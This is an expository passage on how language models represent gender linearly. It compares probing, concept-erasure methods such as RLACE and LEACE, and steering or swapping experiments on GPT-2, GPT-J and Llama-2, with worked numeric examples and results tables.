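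### How a readable direction can be idle

Later layers may not use the information that a probe can detect. Suppose two coordinates are both 1 for female texts and −1 for male texts, but the next layer uses only the second. A probe on the first coordinate classifies every text correctly, but changing that coordinate doesn't change the output.

Adding a vector tests whether a change along a direction is enough to change the output. Removing the direction, by giving every text the same position along it, tests whether the model needs it. The removal test can miss a direction that the model uses. For example, if two coordinates encode gender equally and the next layer uses their sum, removing one halves the signal without changing its sign, so the model may still choose the right pronoun. Adding a vector can also mislead, because a large enough vector can change the output even along a direction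 in which ordinary male and female texts hardly differ.

In informal forum experiments on the 48-layer version of GPT-2, a linear classifier could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with 95% accuracy, using hidden states from the middle of the network. Removing the classifier's direction hardly changed the model's output, and a new classifier still reached 90% accuracy. Another method, RLACE, finds a direction to remove by training it against a classifier that is itself trained to recover the gender. Removing the single direction RLACE found, which had a cosine of 0.6 with the first, lowered accuracy to about 50%. It also changed the output much more, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was appropriate.

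One reader replied that when one flat boundary separates two groups almost perfectly, many others usually do too, and a few borderline sentences determine which one the classifier learns. Another suggested that gender has so many connotations that a model would represent it redundantly. A developer of both removal methods said that the discrepancy had surprised the developers too, and that the direction that best classifies a concept needn't be the one whose removal best hides it.

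The two-coordinate example shows why. Removing the probe's direction, (1, −0.8), leaves 62% of the distance between the male and female averages, and a new classifier still reaches 59% accuracy. Removing the mean difference makes the averages equal, and a linear classifier then does no better than chance. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain that the classifier in the original removal method depends mainly on points near the boundary, while an average depends on all of them.

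*Null It Out* (2020) introduced a method that repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction, because several directions can each carry part of the information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that this method needed 10 to 15 rounds to hide gender in GloVe embeddings from linear classifiers, while removing the mean difference took one. So needing 10 or more rounds doesn't show that gender takes up 10 or more dimensions. The researchers also found that removing random directions instead produced some of the apparent benefits of the extra rounds, such as lower scores on a standard bias test.

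Their test favoured a single direction, because they chose the male and female words by their closeness to he − she and its opposite. Words labelled by people would be a harder test.

### Swapping and editing gender in GPT-J

Swapping avoids one weakness of adding and removing, because it keeps each position within the normal range. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tested swapping in GPT-J with pairs of texts such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". The swap replaces one text's position along a direction with the other's and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. If the direction contains all the gender information the model uses, the prediction should change to match the one for the other text.

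Probe directions failed this test in GPT-J, doing almost as badly as the difference between the unembedding vectors for "she" and "he". RLACE did much better. A new method, which uses gradient descent to search for the direction along which swapping works best, did slightly better than RLACE. Fabien trained the direction on short English sentences in which "she" or "he" leads to "her" or "his". It also worked on French texts and on harder texts, such as those in which the model associates "her" with pink and "his" with blue, so it does more than exchange two English pronouns. Probes worked better in GPT-2 than in GPT-J.

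The gender direction also changed gradually through the network, and the cosines between directions from different layers could be small. This limits what one vector can represent in a deep model. Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the new method, which worked much less well on a larger set of ordinary web texts with the names and pronouns swapped automatically. Removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well on those texts. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

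*Gender Vectors in ROME's Latent Space* edited GPT-J's weights using ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by finding a new output vector for one feed-forward layer. The author made GPT-J give the opposite gender for 1,000 first names and recorded how each edit changed that vector. A linear classifier trained on 70% of the changes correctly labeled all of the remaining 30% as male-to-female or female-to-male.

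The author then searched vectors with every entry between −1 and 1 for the one that the classifier would most confidently label female-to-male. Adding this vector changed the gender the model gave for "Ani" from female to male and left "David" male. Subtracting it changed "David" to female. The method failed for "Sabrina", for unknown reasons.

So one vector and its negative can change the answer for several names. But ROME had optimised each edit to produce the word for the opposite gender, and the changes may be easy to separate for that reason alone. The experiment doesn't show that the unedited model uses this direction to find the gender of a name. The vector is also long, because the highest score within the limits requires every entry to be 1 or −1, which gives a length of 64 in 4,096 dimensions.

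### What survives removal

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined word embeddings after Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction had been removed. They took the 500 most strongly male-associated words and the 500 most strongly female-associated words, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. K-means, run without labels, split these words into two clusters that matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal.

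After the male-to-female direction is removed, "nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Removing one direction changes most distances between words very little, so neighbouring words mostly stay neighbours. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words still predicted which gender 4,000 others had originally leaned towards with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before the removal.

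K-means puts each word in the cluster with the nearer centre, so the boundary between two clusters is flat and the 92.5% is the accuracy of a linear classifier. This result shows that the first principal component of ten word pairs misses much of the linear information about which words have male or female associations. It isn't evidence against parallel differences within pairs such as "king" and "queen". Words about care may cluster because they share a topic, and that topic predicts their gender association even if nothing else in the vectors does.

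Can a better choice of direction remove all the linear information? *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that provably stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept. The proof rests on a simple condition, which He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, restate: no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, exactly when the two groups have the same average. For two groups, the formula amounts to

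$$x' = x - \frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\Delta}\,\Delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta,$$

where μ is the overall average, Δ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the states.

So LEACE measures gender with the probe's weights and then moves the state along the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example, with positions measured from the overall average, it replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0.8x₂, x₂). This makes the male and female averages equal with the smallest average squared change. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also make them equal, but if there are equally many male and female states, the average squared change would be 1.25, compared with 0.61 for LEACE.

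The guarantee holds for the data used to compute the formula, and only approximately for new data. It covers only linear methods. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a nonlinear classifier still scored 81.6% after they removed the mean difference, slightly less than the 85.0% it scored after the many rounds of the older method.

Equal averages can also hide differences within groups. Suppose 75% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 25% are pilots, while the men have the opposite proportions. After erasure, the average positions along some direction are:

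| | Nurses | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −1 | 3 |
| Men | −3 | 1 |

The women average 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the men also average 0, so the guarantee holds. But within each profession, women are two units higher than men, and anyone who knows a person's profession can use this difference to recover their gender.

Making men and women equal within each profession doesn't solve the problem either. If male and female nurses both averaged a, and male and female pilots both averaged b, the women would average 0.75a + 0.25b and the men 0.25a + 0.75b. These are equal only if a = b, and then no linear classifier could detect the profession. He and colleagues prove more generally that if two yes-or-no attributes are associated, no edit can hide one of them both overall and within each group of the other while keeping the other linearly readable. They found such leftover information after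 LEACE in all four image models they tested, using 85 pairs of labels for celebrity photographs.

### Changing the output without hiding the original gender

In an October 2026 experiment on Llama-2-7B, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*) gave the model short biographies followed by a cue to continue. They added a vector to the last hidden state and checked whether the model then gave more probability to words of the target gender. They also trained new nonlinear classifiers (probes) on the changed states to test whether the person's original gender and profession could still be recovered.

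In the paper's own method, an encoder is trained to turn the hidden state into 512 numbers that are as independent of gender as possible. A decoder then rebuilds the state from these numbers and a gender label, so changing the label changes the gender represented in the rebuilt state. The other methods shift the average state of one gender to that of the other, add a steering vector, or match both the average and the covariance.

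| Method | Model prefers target gender | Probe recovers original gender | Probe recovers profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Matching the average | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| Adding a vector | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| Matching average and covariance | 90.2% | 89.1% | 54.4% |
| Encoder and decoder | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

Adding a vector gave the intended preference in 92.6% of cases but made the original gender easier to recover. Adding the same vector to every state couldn't have made gender easier to recover, because a newly trained probe could cancel the shift by adjusting its constant term. The vector must therefore have depended on the person's original gender, which allowed a probe to recover that gender from the vector itself.

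Suppose half of the texts of each gender make the gender clear and half don't. Clearly female texts are at 1 along the gender direction, clearly male texts are at −1, and all the others are at 0. A probe classifies 75% of the texts correctly, since it has to guess for the unclear ones. If we then add 3 to every male text, the male texts are at 2 or 3 and the female texts stay at 0 or 1. The model now prefers female words after every male text, but a probe can identify every male text. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* similarly warns that an edit that depends on the true label can increase the information available to nonlinear methods, even when it removes all the linear information.

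The 99.3% result therefore doesn't show that gender lies partly off the line, because the probe in the example gets 100% even though gender lies entirely on one line. A direct test would give all texts the same position along the line and then train a nonlinear probe to predict gender.

Matching the average and covariance comes closer to such a test. If male and female states differed only in those two ways, matching them would leave nothing for probes to recover, but probes still got 89.1%. This suggests that the difference is more complicated than a shift along one line. Differences within professions, as in the example of nurses and pilots, could be enough to produce it.

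The encoder and decoder left much less information about gender. Guessing the more common gender would be right about 54% of the time, so the method removed roughly 60% of the probes' accuracy above that level. It also lowered accuracy at predicting profession by 6.7 percentage points. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because professions with many more women than men themselves carry information about gender.

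Simai and colleagues also tested probes trained before the edit, without retraining them. Shifting the average alone made these probes classify 99.97% of the female biographies in BERT as male, and at least 99.5% in two other models. Adding one vector can thus move nearly all the states across the original boundary between female and male, even if a probe trained after the edit can still find traces of the original gender.

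A single vector also did well at steering longer texts. When Llama-2-7B wrote 40 tokens per biography, adding the vector reduced the number of words of the original gender from 13 to 3. A version of the nonlinear method that adjusts the shift to each text reduced it to 0. Both made the text slightly less natural. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the unmodified model, rose from 2.28 to 2.36 with the fixed vector and to 2.46 with the nonlinear method. A fixed vector couldn't do nearly as well as an adjusted shift if the change from male to female words needed a very different shift for each text. But like the steering on "Long live the", this edit acts directly on the next token's scores, so it doesn't show that a fixed vector would work as well in the middle layers.
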